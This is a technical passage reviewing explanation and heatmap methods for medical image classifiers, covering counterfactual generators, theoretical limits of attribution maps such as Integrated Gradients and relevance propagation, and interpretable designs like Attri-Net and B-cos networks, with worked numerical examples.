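If the user requests a pneumothorax probability α of 0.1 and the classifier returns 0.6, the penalty is 0.55, and it falls to zero when the classifier returns 0.1. A second term, from a discriminator, favors realistic images, and a third trains the generator to reproduce the original scan when α equals the classifier's output for that scan. Raising α in steps produces a series of images in which the features that raise the classifier's output become more pronounced.

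These terms conflict. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* that adding them up always gives a compromise between realism, similarity and the change of class. The result depends on the weights the developer chose, such as λ, which was 100 in VA-GAN. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) instead treats the three as separate objectives.

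### Differences between groups of patients

VA-GAN does not use a classifier. Baumgartner and colleagues designed it this way because a classifier may use only some signs of a disease if those are sufficient, and its heatmap will then miss the others. To demonstrate this, they made 10,000 artificial images, half pure noise and half with two squares added. One square was always in the centre, and the other was at the upper left or the lower right. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation marked mostly the central square, which was enough to identify the class. VA-GAN marked both squares completely. The correlation between its maps and the true squares averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for CAM and 0.36 for Integrated Gradients.

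A map scores well on this test if it describes the patients, whether or not it describes the model. The classifier may have used only the central square, so the other methods' low scores are not evidence that they explain it poorly.

The researchers also trained VA-GAN on 5,778 brain MRI scans from 1,288 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline that often precedes it. For 50 people in the test set who had progressed from the milder condition to Alzheimer's, they subtracted an early scan from a later one and compared the real change with the generated map. The correlation averaged 0.27, about twice that of Integrated Gradients (0.13). In the examples, the generated maps showed shrinkage of the hippocampus and around the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, as expected in Alzheimer's disease. The real differences also included noise, misalignment and ordinary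 ageing, so even a perfect map of the disease could not have reached a correlation of 1.

Ageing also affects the generated maps, because a network that learns the difference between two groups learns every consistent difference. A VA-GAN trained on radiographs with and without a pneumothorax would probably learn to erase chest drains, since drains are used to treat the condition. The method also requires knowing that a patient has the disease before it can produce a map, so it cannot help with the diagnosis.

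### Steering the image with a classifier

Progressive exaggeration trains its generator together with the classifier's outputs, so each new classifier needs a new generator. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, avoid this by training an autoencoder separately. Its encoder E compresses a radiograph into a shorter list of numbers z, called the latent code, and its decoder D (here not a critic) turns the code back into an image. The method computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code and moves the code along it:

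z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here λ sets the size and direction of the step. Decoding z_λ for a range of λ values gives a short video in which, for example, a heart shrinks and grows. The researchers chose the range so that the prediction fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other. For a still map, they took the largest absolute difference at each pixel between these images and the decoded image at λ = 0. The method works with any classifier whose gradients can be calculated, and several classifiers can share one autoencoder.

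Cohen and colleagues tested the method on three published chest classifiers. Its maps overlapped with experts' outlines about as well as gradient maps did. For pneumothorax, all the methods had almost no overlap (0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1), although one of the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78. One of the two radiologists thought that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax just because there was a chest tube. Both radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, on a five-point scale, with gradient maps and with the new maps and videos. The new method raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average. For wrong predictions the change was 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant, so the maps did not make the radiologists more suspicious of errors.

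Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *ACAT*, also search among latent codes, but they take 20 small steps and add a penalty for moving away from the starting code. Their method minimises

−ln p_t(D(z)) + 100 × Σ_k |z_k − E(x)_k|

where p_t is the classifier's probability for the target class. The first term is large when the classifier considers the target class unlikely. The second keeps the patient's individual features in place. On brain CT scans of stroke patients, the researchers checked whether the map's highest point lay in the correct one of six regions. It did in 65.1% of cases, compared with 58.4% for the latent shift of Cohen and colleagues, 61.3% for the input gradient and 11.7% for Grad-CAM. The standard errors were about 2 points for the first three methods, so the lead over the input gradient could be due to chance. Fontanella and colleagues then fed the maps into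 a second classifier as a guide to where to look, which raised accuracy from 71.4% to 72.6% on the brain scans and from 67.7% to 70.8% on lung scans.

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, can replace the GAN or the autoencoder. The classifier's gradient then guides the noise removal. The objective still trades off the same requirements, and a more realistic image does not necessarily show more accurately what the classifier uses.

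### Attri-Net: a diagnosis from the difference map

The second classifier in ACAT uses the difference maps as a guide but also sees the scan itself. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, build a classifier whose final step sees only the difference map. It works in three steps:

1. For each finding c, such as an enlarged heart, a generator produces the map M_c(x) that would remove the finding from the radiograph. One network serves all findings, and a code for the finding adjusts its layers.
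2. During training, a discriminator compares x + M_c(x) with real radiographs that lack the finding, as in VA-GAN. A penalty keeps the maps small, and counts double for patients without the finding, whose maps should be almost blank.
3. The program averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which reduces a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels to 100 numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies the sigmoid function to get the probability.

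If the map darkens a block at the edge of the heart by 0.5 on average, and the weight there is −6, the block adds (−0.5) × (−6) = 3 to the score. The heatmap for the user shows only the positive products. As with CAM, the contributions add up exactly to the score, but omitting the negative ones again hides evidence against the finding.

Sun and colleagues train all the parts together, so the classification error also shapes the maps. A further loss term pulls each map towards the average for its class. On two collections of chest radiographs, the classifier did about as well as a standard network, ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.873 against 0.875 on CheXpert and 0.779 against 0.778 on ChestX-ray8. On a third, VinDr-CXR, it scored 0.789, above ResNet-50's 0.764 but below the 0.836 of another interpretable network.

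To test whether the maps distinguish patients with a finding from those without it, the researchers arranged maps in groups of four, only one of which came from a patient with the finding. They measured the share of the total importance that fell on that patient's map, which would be 0.25 by chance. Attri-Net scored 0.951 on ChestX-ray8, and the next best method, Gifsplanation applied to ResNet-50, scored 0.688. However, the penalty on map size trains Attri-Net for almost exactly this result. When Sun and colleagues added the loss terms one at a time, the score was 0.436 with the classification error alone, 0.665 after adding the discriminator and 0.954 after also adding the size penalty. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that on VinDr-CXR the discriminator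 lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.16 before the size penalty raised it to 0.53.

The maps were less good at marking the disease. On ChestX-ray8, 15.8% of their importance fell inside the experts' boxes, compared with 27.8% for SHAP on ResNet-50. The 2023 paper suggests that importance outside the boxes may come from other changes that accompany the disease. To raise this share, Sun and colleagues added a training term that rewards importance inside the boxes. Few radiographs had boxes, so for the others they combined the boxes from different patients with the same finding into one outline. On ChestX-ray8 the share rose to 32.7%, while the AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.774. On CheXpert the share rose from 20.7% to 40.0%, and the AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.848. Some improvement in the share was to be expected, because the training term rewards nearly the same ratio that the test measures.

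Sun and colleagues call the explanations faithful because the prediction is computed directly from the map. Their proof covers only this last step, not how the generator, itself a deep network, produces the map from the radiograph. The generator could respond to a chest drain by altering the lung next to it. The map would then mark the lung even though the evidence came from the drain, and the prediction would still follow exactly from the map. The discriminator discourages such a change because the altered image has to look like a real radiograph, but it doesn't rule it out. In an experiment with planted text markers, the average map for the finding did show the marker.

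### Features the generator cannot draw, and changes no one can see

An autoencoder discards some detail when it compresses a scan, and the classifier may have been using that detail. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect by running their classifiers on radiographs and on the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, with no shift in the code. For patients with the finding, the prediction fell by 0.12 on average. In one classifier, the average prediction for pleural effusion fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Whatever caused the drop was missing from every image in the video, so it could not appear in the difference map. Running the same check for each map could warn the viewer when the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the real scan are far apart.

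A larger latent code preserves more detail, but it also gives the method more freedom to change the prediction in meaningless ways. Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial changes, which are too small for a person to notice but change the output completely. For example, a classifier might score a radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) by multiplying each pixel by +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Changing every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers the score, lowers it by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 5 points. The score falls from 2.31 to −2.71 and the probability from 0.91 to 0.06, yet the two radiographs look the same. The altered image meets two of the three requirements, because the class has changed and the scan has hardly changed. But the difference map, rescaled for display, would be a speckled pattern with no anatomical meaning.

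Penalties on the map's size and roughness do not solve the problem. Baumgartner and colleagues tried them in a version of their method that replaced the critic with a classifier. On the artificial images, the maps marked only the edges of the squares, and their correlation with the ground truth was 0.06.

Changing the latent code instead of the pixels helps because the decoder has learned to produce images that resemble radiographs. How much it helps depends on the length of the code. When Cohen and colleagues used a long code, the images changed in scattered spots that seemed unrelated to the disease. With a shorter code, the size of the heart changed smoothly, but if the code was too short, the ribs disappeared. They settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. The longer codes gave maps that overlapped more with the experts' boxes, even though the videos looked worse. The distance penalty in ACAT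 is a further safeguard against invisible changes, but a better localization score does not prove that none remain.

It is safer to let the classifier influence which part of a scan is repainted, but not what the repainted part looks like. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, train one network to fill holes in scans with healthy-looking tissue, using only scans of healthy people. A second network learns to choose a small area to repaint so that the classifier's score falls. On mammograms, this method found 45% of the annotated masses, counting even a slight overlap as a find, while Grad-CAM and the input gradient found at most 28% and 30%.

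The researchers also checked how the repainting itself affected the classifier. Repainting healthy tissue left the AUROC at 0.89, which suggests that the new tissue does not disturb the classifier. Repainting diseased regions lowered the AUROC to 0.86. That is a small drop for a classifier meant to find masses, so either the classifier also used tissue elsewhere in the breast or the repainting left traces of the mass.

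### Pasting the highlighted part across

Even a realistic counterfactual image can contain changes that the classifier ignores. For example, a generator may brighten a shoulder while removing a pneumothorax because it learned both changes from the same group of patients. The classifier's output changes, but a plain difference map doesn't show which alteration caused this.

Eckstein and colleagues developed a method called Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals (DAC). They first train a cycle-consistent GAN to translate images between two classes, without involving the classifier. For each real image x_R of class i, they generate a counterfactual x_C of class j, and discard the pair if the classifier gives x_C a probability below 0.8 of being class j. They then attribute the change in the classifier's output to the pixels that differ between the two images. One version applies Integrated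 Gradients to the probability of class j, using x_R as the baseline instead of the usual black image and x_C as the endpoint. A pixel gets no attribution if it is the same in both images, or if the classifier doesn't respond to it anywhere along the path between them.

The last step tests the map. The program selects the highest-scoring pixels, copies that part of the real image into the counterfactual and runs the classifier on the hybrid. If the selected part contains what the classifier uses, the prediction should flip back to the original class. The program repeats this with different cut-offs to find a small part with a large effect. It chooses the part with the lowest score, calculated as the part's share of the image minus the rise in the probability of class i.

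Suppose a classifier gives a radiograph a pneumothorax score of 2.31, and the generated version without pneumothorax a score of −2.69. The images differ by 5 units of brightness at a chest drain, by 5 in the upper lung and by 8 at the shoulder. Each unit moves the score by 0.8 at the drain, by 0.2 in the lung and not at all at the shoulder. A plain difference map is brightest at the shoulder. The attribution divides the probability change of 0.846 into 0.677 for the drain, 0.169 for the lung and 0 for the shoulder. Pasting each part of the real radiograph into the generated one gives:

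| Part pasted | Share of image | Score | Probability of pneumothorax | Share minus rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.69 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Shoulder | 0.10 | −2.69 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| Upper lung | 0.20 | −1.69 | 0.156 | 0.108 |
| Drain | 0.03 | 1.31 | 0.788 | −0.694 |
| Drain and upper lung | 0.23 | 2.31 | 0.910 | −0.616 |

With a decision threshold of 0.5, the drain alone flips the class back. Adding the lung raises the probability further, but not by enough to justify the extra area, so the final map shows only the drain. The map accurately reflects this classifier, which relies mainly on a shortcut.

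To compare methods, Eckstein and colleagues plotted the rise in probability against the size of the pasted part and measured the area under the curve. The hardest of their four datasets consisted of electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A classifier can tell from these images which of six chemical messengers a synapse releases, though human experts cannot. The best version of the new method scored 0.79, the plain difference map 0.63 and Integrated Gradients with its usual baseline 0.56. Random maps scored 0.41 and Grad-CAM 0.28. On handwritten digits, the plain difference map and the best version of the new method both scored 0.84. The difference map did worse when the generator had many irrelevant details to alter. The test favors the new method because the older heatmaps were made without the counterfactual image into which the researchers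 pasted the selected parts. None of the four datasets contained clinical scans.

A successful flip means that the pasted part is enough to restore the prediction, given the rest of the generated image, but another part might have been enough too. If the drain and the collapsed lung could each restore the prediction alone, the map would show only the drain, because it is smaller. The method also gives no map for patients whose counterfactual image fails the 0.8 check, and the remaining patients may not be typical. Eckstein and colleagues add that a GAN may learn only some of the differences between two classes, so the method can miss features the classifier uses. Each pair of classes also needs its own GAN, so six classes need 15 GANs and 14 classes would need 91.

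## What mathematics guarantees and what it rules out

Several heatmap methods have a proof that their values add up to a specific total. In a class activation map, the total is the number of grid positions times the difference between the class score and the bias. For Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, it is the change in output between a baseline and the scan. These proofs hold for every scan, not just those tested in an experiment. But the total doesn't determine the individual values, of which there are 102,400 in a map of a 320 by 320 pixel radiograph.

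### A fixed total leaves the map open

Completeness requires only that the map's values add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), where x is the scan and x′ is the baseline image. A method that assigned the whole change to the top left pixel and zero to all the others would satisfy it. The map therefore depends on the rest of the method, and for Integrated Gradients it depends heavily on the baseline.

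Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − x′_i. If the baseline is black and the pixel is black too, this factor is zero, and so is the pixel's value on the map, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so the problem affects pneumothorax, which appears as a dark region without lung markings. Suppose a classifier computes its pneumothorax score from the brightness b of the upper lung, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as z = 3 − 10b. A normal lung has a brightness of 0.4 and scores −1. This patient's has a brightness of 0.1 and scores 2. The gradient is −10 everywhere, so the map's value for the upper lung is −10 times the difference in brightness from the baseline:

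| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Value for the upper lung |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 3 | −1 |
| Normal lung (0.4) | −1 | +3 |
| White (1) | −7 | +9 |

Completeness holds in every row. The collapsed lung counts as slight evidence against a pneumothorax when the baseline is black, because it is a little brighter than black, but as evidence for one when the baseline is a normal lung. Comparing with a normal lung is closer to what a radiologist wants to know, but it requires a believable healthy version of the same patient, which the generative methods try to supply.

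Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that the coding of brightness had a large effect on Integrated Gradients heatmaps. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, some of which had a translucent watermark that brightened part of the picture. Integrated Gradients gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average area. They then repeated the experiment with the coding inverted, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks classified the pictures equally well, but in networks that had seen watermarks during training, adding a watermark now lowered the importance of the area, although the pictures looked the same as before. A baseline of zeros would explain this, because a bright watermark is close to zero in the inverted coding.

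### Maps that add up but barely depend on the class

The z+ rule, a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, divides each neuron's share of the class score among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. The fractions add up to 1, so the finished map sums to the class score. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that in a deep network this map nevertheless looks almost the same for every class.

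In each layer, the rule multiplies the shares by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which all columns are multiples of one another. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any starting vector gives the same pattern up to scale. The class enters the calculation only through the starting vector, so in this limit it affects only the scale, which is lost when software rescales the map.

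For example, take a network with two units in every layer. Each unit passes two thirds of its share to the unit directly below it and one third to the other one. For "pneumothorax" the calculation starts with everything in the left unit, and for "edema" with everything in the right unit:

| Layers passed | Pneumothorax: left, right | Edema: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
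| 2 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a structural similarity index where 1 means identical. Several methods scored very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The proof covers the z+ rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use. Guided backpropagation fails in a similar way for a different reason, since it sets negative gradients to zero at each layer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) derives similar results from milder assumptions that also cover guided backpropagation.

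Ordinary gradients, Integrated Gradients, CAM, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP do not have this defect. Neither does DeepLIFT, a backpropagation method that lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. Contrastive relevance propagation subtracts the map for the other classes, which makes the result look more class-specific, but Sixt and colleagues found that the underlying convergence remains.

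The defect went unnoticed for some time, partly because the usual test photographs contain only one object. Researchers had also used the z+ rule on brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. Sixt and colleagues think the defect may do little harm there, because simple local features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain no evidence for a competing class. Chest radiographs often show several findings at once, so a map that is nearly the same for all of them would be much more misleading.

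### What a complete map cannot tell its user

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, and their maps change with the class. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a user can infer from such maps about how the classifier would respond to a change in the scan. For example, a developer may want to know whether the output depends on a watermark on a radiograph.

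In their set-up, the user picks a feature j, whose value in the scan is x_j, and considers changes of at most δ while everything else stays the same. The hypothesis is that the output over this range follows a function g₀, such as a constant, and the alternative is that it follows another function g₁, such as a rising line. The user has only the map to go by, so any way of deciding amounts to a rule h that turns the map's values into a probability of rejecting g₀.

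The specificity of h is the probability that it correctly keeps g₀, taken for whichever model that follows g₀ gives the worst result. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects g₀, again for the worst model that follows g₁. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the map and rejects g₀ with a fixed probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These values already reach the limit, so no way of reading the map can guarantee a better result than guessing.

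The theorem requires the heatmap method to be complete and linear. For completeness, the baseline may be a single image or an average over many. Linear here means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around x_j and that the baseline does not lie entirely within the range of interest. Finally, the type of model must be flexible enough to follow g₀ or g₁ within the range and two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

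The proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then fixes the feature's value on the map as F(x) − F(x′), which depends on the output at only two points. A model can do anything near the scan and then bend further away to reach whatever output it needs at the baseline. Suppose the feature has a brightness of 0.5 in the scan, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Here are four possible models, with straight lines between the listed points:

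| Behaviour near 0.5 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Value on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −4 |

The map's value is 1 whether the output rises, falls or stays constant. The two rising models behave identically near the scan, but their map values have opposite signs. Linearity extends the argument to images, because a network can respond to one feature and ignore all the others. So a value of zero on a hospital's text marker does not prove that the classifier ignores it, and a positive value does not prove that brightening the marker would raise the score.

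Training does not choose among all possible networks at random, so the networks it produces may behave better than the worst cases in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this possibility with a simple family of models, ax^n − x, where a comes from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the map's value disagrees with the direction of the output in 25% to 50% of these models.

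They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For 20 test examples per network, they changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether the map predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing on almost all the datasets. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but no better on the images.

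The image experiments tested ten single pixels per picture, and none of the pictures were scans. People usually look at patches of a heatmap rather than single pixels. The theorem also extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't measure how often a red patch the size of a chest drain would mislead someone.

The theorem does not rule out answering some narrower questions. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. If the user asks only about extremely small changes to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, while complete and linear methods can still fail because their values depend on a distant baseline. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, because its values do not add up to a change in the output, but this does not guarantee that Grad-CAM recovers the model's behaviour.

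The user can also skip the map and run the classifier on altered scans. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. For a watermark of ten pixels that can each change by 5%, about 20,000 runs with random changes give a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1% on the output, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so by the same formula a single pixel needs only five. Testing one particular change, such as covering the watermark with grey, takes one run, but the result applies only to that shade of grey.

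### The region that differs and the region the model needs

All these difficulties concern models that are not linear. Even with a linear model whose weights are known exactly, people disagree about which regions a map should mark. The standard example comes from a 2014 paper by Haufe's group, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked it through for many heatmap methods:

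x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

score = x₁ − x₂ = y

In a medical version, x₁ is the brightness of the place where a lesion would be and x₂ is the brightness of the background. The diagnosis y is 1 with a lesion and −1 without. The exposure n makes the whole scan brighter or darker and has nothing to do with the disease. Four scans are enough to show the effect:

| Scan | Lesion (y) | Exposure (n) | Lesion region (x₁) | Background (x₂) | Score (x₁ − x₂) | Score with the background set to 3.5 |
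|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The background averages 3.5 in both groups, so the background alone is useless for diagnosis. The lesion region alone isn't enough either, because it is brighter in scan D, which has no lesion, than in scan A, which has one. Subtracting the background from the lesion region removes the effect of exposure and classifies all four scans correctly. Replacing the background with its average makes the classifier get A and D wrong.

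A map faithful to the model therefore marks both regions, with weights of +1 and −1, while a map of class differences marks only the lesion region, which averages 4.5 in images with a lesion and 2.5 in images without one. Haufe's group proposed getting the second kind of map from a linear model by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In this example, the covariances are 1 for the lesion region and 0 for the background.

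The background can even have a larger weight than the lesion region. Wilming and colleagues derived the best possible classifier for the case where the noise in the two regions is only partly correlated. The size of the background's weight relative to the lesion region's is c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the lesion region and the background. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is 2.5 times s₂, the background gets twice the weight.

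Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the background a nonzero value in this setting. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared brightness values. The correct value for a linear model is the weight times the difference from the baseline, which is also nonzero unless the background equals the baseline.) Two common tests of faithfulness, which remove or shuffle a feature and measure the loss in performance, also count the background as important. The methods that gave it zero, such as the covariance method, all use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

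Counterfactual methods differ in whether they mark the background. The smallest change that brings scan A to the decision boundary moves both regions to 2.5, so the difference map marks both equally. A generator like VA-GAN, which learns to turn the group with lesions into the group without, would have to lower the lesion region by 2 and leave the background unchanged, because the background is distributed identically in both groups.

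Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the diagnosis. They argue that people assume such an association when they see a highlighted region. A pathologist, they add, might look for familiar patterns in the map and ignore the rest, which would reinforce mistaken beliefs. Clark and colleagues agree, and add that heatmaps can help with quality control only if they respond to informative features. Jacovi and Goldberg, and Poolpol and colleagues, instead judge a map against the model. By their standard, leaving out the background would be a mistake, since the classifier fails without it. Chen and colleagues think the choice between these standards depends on the purpose.

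The four scans support Chen's position, because either kind of map would mislead a developer who saw only that one. The map of class differences would not lead the developer to expect a black background to matter, yet setting the background of scan B to 0 raises the score from −1 to 1 and produces a false alarm. With only the faithful map, the developer might mistake the background for a shortcut, like a chest drain, and remove it. The classifier would then get at least one of the four scans wrong. The faithful map looks the same whether a region is a shortcut or a suppressor, so the developer also has to check whether the region differs between patients with and without the disease.

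The example is deliberately simple, with two features and a linear model. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the diagnosis, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what value a map should give a feature that is weakly associated with it.

### Classifiers built to add up their own maps

Maps computed after training can mislead in many ways. One response is to make the map part of the classifier's own calculation. Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explanations added to opaque ones. Researchers have since built several such classifiers for medical images, including Attri-Net, which computes its diagnosis from a difference map.

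SoftCAM (Djoumessi and Berens, *Soft-CAM*, 2025) changes only the end of a convolutional network. It replaces the pooling and fully connected layers with a layer that calculates the evidence for each class at each grid position. Each class's score is the average of its evidence map. For ResNet-50, which already ends in average pooling and one linear layer, this only changes the order of two sums. The network can compute exactly the same functions as before, and the evidence map is its class activation map, up to a constant. SoftCAM changes VGG-16 more because that network has several fully connected layers.

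In both networks, training can now act on the map directly. Djoumessi and Berens add a penalty to the classification error:

λ₁ × Σ|A| + λ₂ × Σ‖A‖₂

where A stands for the values of the evidence maps. The first term pushes weak evidence to zero and makes the map sparse. The second shrinks large values without removing the small ones.

Accuracy changed little on the three yes-or-no tasks the researchers tested: detecting diabetic retinopathy on retinal photographs, drusen (fatty deposits under the retina) on optical coherence tomography (cross-sectional images of the retina), and pneumonia on chest radiographs. The largest change was on the radiographs, where the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 0.953 to 0.941 with the sparse map. Most of this drop also occurred without the penalty, when accuracy was 0.942. The version without the penalty can compute the same functions as the original, so its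 lower accuracy probably comes from the training runs.

Djoumessi and Berens assessed the maps against lesions that clinicians had marked on 65 retinal photographs and 40 tomography images. They divided each map into 33-by-33-pixel squares and checked how many of the highest-ranked squares overlapped a lesion. The sparse maps from ResNet-50 did best overall, although guided backpropagation scored higher for the top three squares on the photographs.

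Even if an evidence map adds up to the score, the evidence may not come from where the map shows it. By the last layer of a deep network, a grid position can draw on most or all of the image. Two networks could compute the same features, with one storing each feature five positions further to the right and wrapping around at the edge. Their averages would be identical, so they would give every scan the same score, but the shifted network's map would show the evidence in the wrong place. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme shift, but a map that adds up to the score doesn't rule it out. Such a map also doesn't identify the feature behind a high value, which over the upper lung may be the edge of a collapsed lung or a drain that crosses it.

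BagNets address the first of these problems by limiting how much of the image each position can use. In *This actually looks like that* (2024), a BagNet for detecting drusen takes the evidence for each position from a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. The classifier compares the squares with ten learned examples, five for each class, and the paper reports performance comparable to that of state-of-the-art models. A small square still doesn't show which feature inside it mattered. The method probably suits small retinal lesions better than signs that spread over a large area, such as missing lung markings.

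*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with a transformer and produces a heatmap for every grade of diabetic retinopathy in one forward pass. In its example of severe disease, the sparse version showed almost no positive evidence for the other grades. But the attention mechanism lets distant parts of the image influence one another, which loses some of the BagNet's restriction to local evidence.

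### B-cos networks on chest radiographs

B-cos networks extend the exact addition down to the pixels. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos neuron scales the weights to a length of 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on how well the inputs match the weights:

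output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 or −1 when the inputs are proportional to the weights and 0 when they are perpendicular to them. Arya and colleagues used B = 2. With that setting and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, inputs of 3 and 4 have a cosine of 1 and give an output of 5. For inputs of 5 and 0, an ordinary neuron with the same weights would give 3, but the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

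For a given scan, all these factors are fixed numbers, so the whole network reduces to one weight for each input value. The class score is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. The network receives each pixel twice, once as x and once as 1 − x. A black pixel therefore has one input of 1 and can contribute to the score, which avoids the problem that Integrated Gradients has with a black baseline.

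Removing a pixel can still change the score by a different amount than the pixel's contribution, because the weights depend on the scan. In the example with inputs of 3 and 4, the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. If the second input becomes 0, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output falls from 5 to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than 3.2. The map shows exactly how the network computed this score, but predicting the score of an altered scan requires running the network again.

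Standard B-cos maps also have a grid pattern because the network reduces resolution by keeping only every second value. Arya and colleagues removed the pattern by filtering out fine detail before this step, either with a blur (BlurPool) or by cutting off high frequencies (ASAP).

The effect of the B-cos design on performance depends on the training and the measure. On a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), an ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 83.5% and an AUROC of 0.833. The B-cos version with the blur had an accuracy of 79.2% and an AUROC of 0.871, and it detected 79% of the pneumonia cases, compared with 51% for the ordinary network. For this comparison, the researchers trained both networks on extra samples of the rarer class. Without those samples, the B-cos version was slightly ahead in accuracy too (84.1% against 83.4%). On VinDr-CXR, which has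 14 findings, the average precision of ResNet-50 rose from 50.6% to 53.5% with the standard B-cos design, but fell to 47.8% when the blur was added to remove the grid pattern.

Arya and colleagues conclude that the built-in maps locate disease better than Grad-CAM on ordinary networks. Their detailed results only partly support this. The table compares Grad-CAM on the ordinary network with the built-in map of the B-cos version with the blur. Overlap is the area shared by the experts' boxes and the brightest part of the map (values above half the maximum), divided by the total area the two cover. The other measure is the share of the map's positive importance that falls inside the boxes. All figures are percentages.

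| Data and network | Overlap: Grad-CAM | Overlap: built-in map | Share inside boxes: Grad-CAM | Share inside boxes: built-in map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA, ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| RSNA, ConvNeXt-base | 18.7 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| VinDr-CXR, ResNet-50 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| VinDr-CXR, ConvNeXt-tiny | 17.3 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| VinDr-CXR, ConvNeXt-base | 15.6 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
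| VinDr-CXR, DenseNet-121 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

Grad-CAM overlaps more with the boxes in five of the six comparisons, while the built-in map has the larger share inside the boxes in four. The overlap measure favours smooth maps. A detailed map with a few very bright pixels has little area above half its maximum, so it overlaps poorly with a large box even if those pixels are all inside it.

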